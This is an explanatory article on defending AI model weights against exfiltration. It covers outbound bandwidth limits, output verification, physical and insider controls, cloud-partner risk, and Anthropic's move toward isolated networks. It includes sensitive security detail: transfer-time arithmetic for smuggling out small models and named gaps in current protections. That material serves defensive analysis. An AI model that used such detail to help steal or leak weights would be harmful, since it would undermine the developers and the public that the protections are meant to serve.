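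Developers can also check what the traffic contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining outbound limits with a rule that every message leaving a model server must match an incoming request, so the server can't send data unprompted. Identity checks on users make it easier to trace whoever sent the requests.

A matching request does not prove that the reply is a genuine answer, so the paper adds verification of the model's output. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype of this kind. The prototype, which runs on the company's live service, checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic and found one harmless fault. This is evidence that such checks are practical at scale, but it does not show how reliably they would detect a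 theft.

### Insiders, cloud partners and stolen drives

A network limit can't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, so other measures are needed. RAND's examples from SL2 onward include encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a separate system, so that a stolen drive is useless by itself. At SL3, guards or locks protect the data centre at all times, and at SL4 nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines. Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres in October 2026, while it was expanding its own data centres.

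Insiders are harder to stop, and ASL-3 covers only "basic" ones, meaning people without access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic excludes anyone who has such access or can request it, along with state hackers who target the company specifically. Two-party approval and outbound limits may still hinder these attackers, but Anthropic did not claim to be highly protected against them. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's SL3, which is meant to withstand insiders in general.

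*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and argues that this must include teams at its cloud partners, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This is a claim about what the promise covers, not evidence that any of the three has tried to steal weights. But a cloud company's staff may have physical access to the machines that run a customer's model, and a limit on the customer's own network does not restrict them.

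Anthropic requires partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. Its 2025 report lists several, including insider threat protections, audit logs and approval for access to deployed models. Outbound limits are not on that list, although partners may use them anyway.

### Smaller models

Outbound traffic limits give less protection to smaller files. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 3.5 GB, which can be sent over a 10 megabit-per-second connection in 47 minutes, so a security team would have to notice and respond within that time. At 400 KB per hour, the same file would take a year to send, compared with 285 years for a 1 TB file.

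Lowering the limit in proportion to model size soon makes smaller models unusable. For a 3.5 GB model, a limit of 5% of the model's size per year is about 44 bits per second, or little more than one token per second. RAND acknowledges that limits may stop being workable if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities.

### Towards isolated networks

Anthropic described its 2025 limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In May 2026, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much isolation reduced productivity. It planned to put systems that run models into isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes lacked matching physical security because Anthropic prioritised other work.

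Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections but allows the details to change, so it does not guarantee outbound limits in particular. For models with more dangerous abilities, such as replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, the policy recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that recommendation regardless of what its competitors do.

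Developers do not publish their RAND levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on parts of SL4. If that is right, most had not reached the level at which RAND recommends using hardware to limit all outgoing traffic.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to allow time for new protections. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress on safety and security by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).
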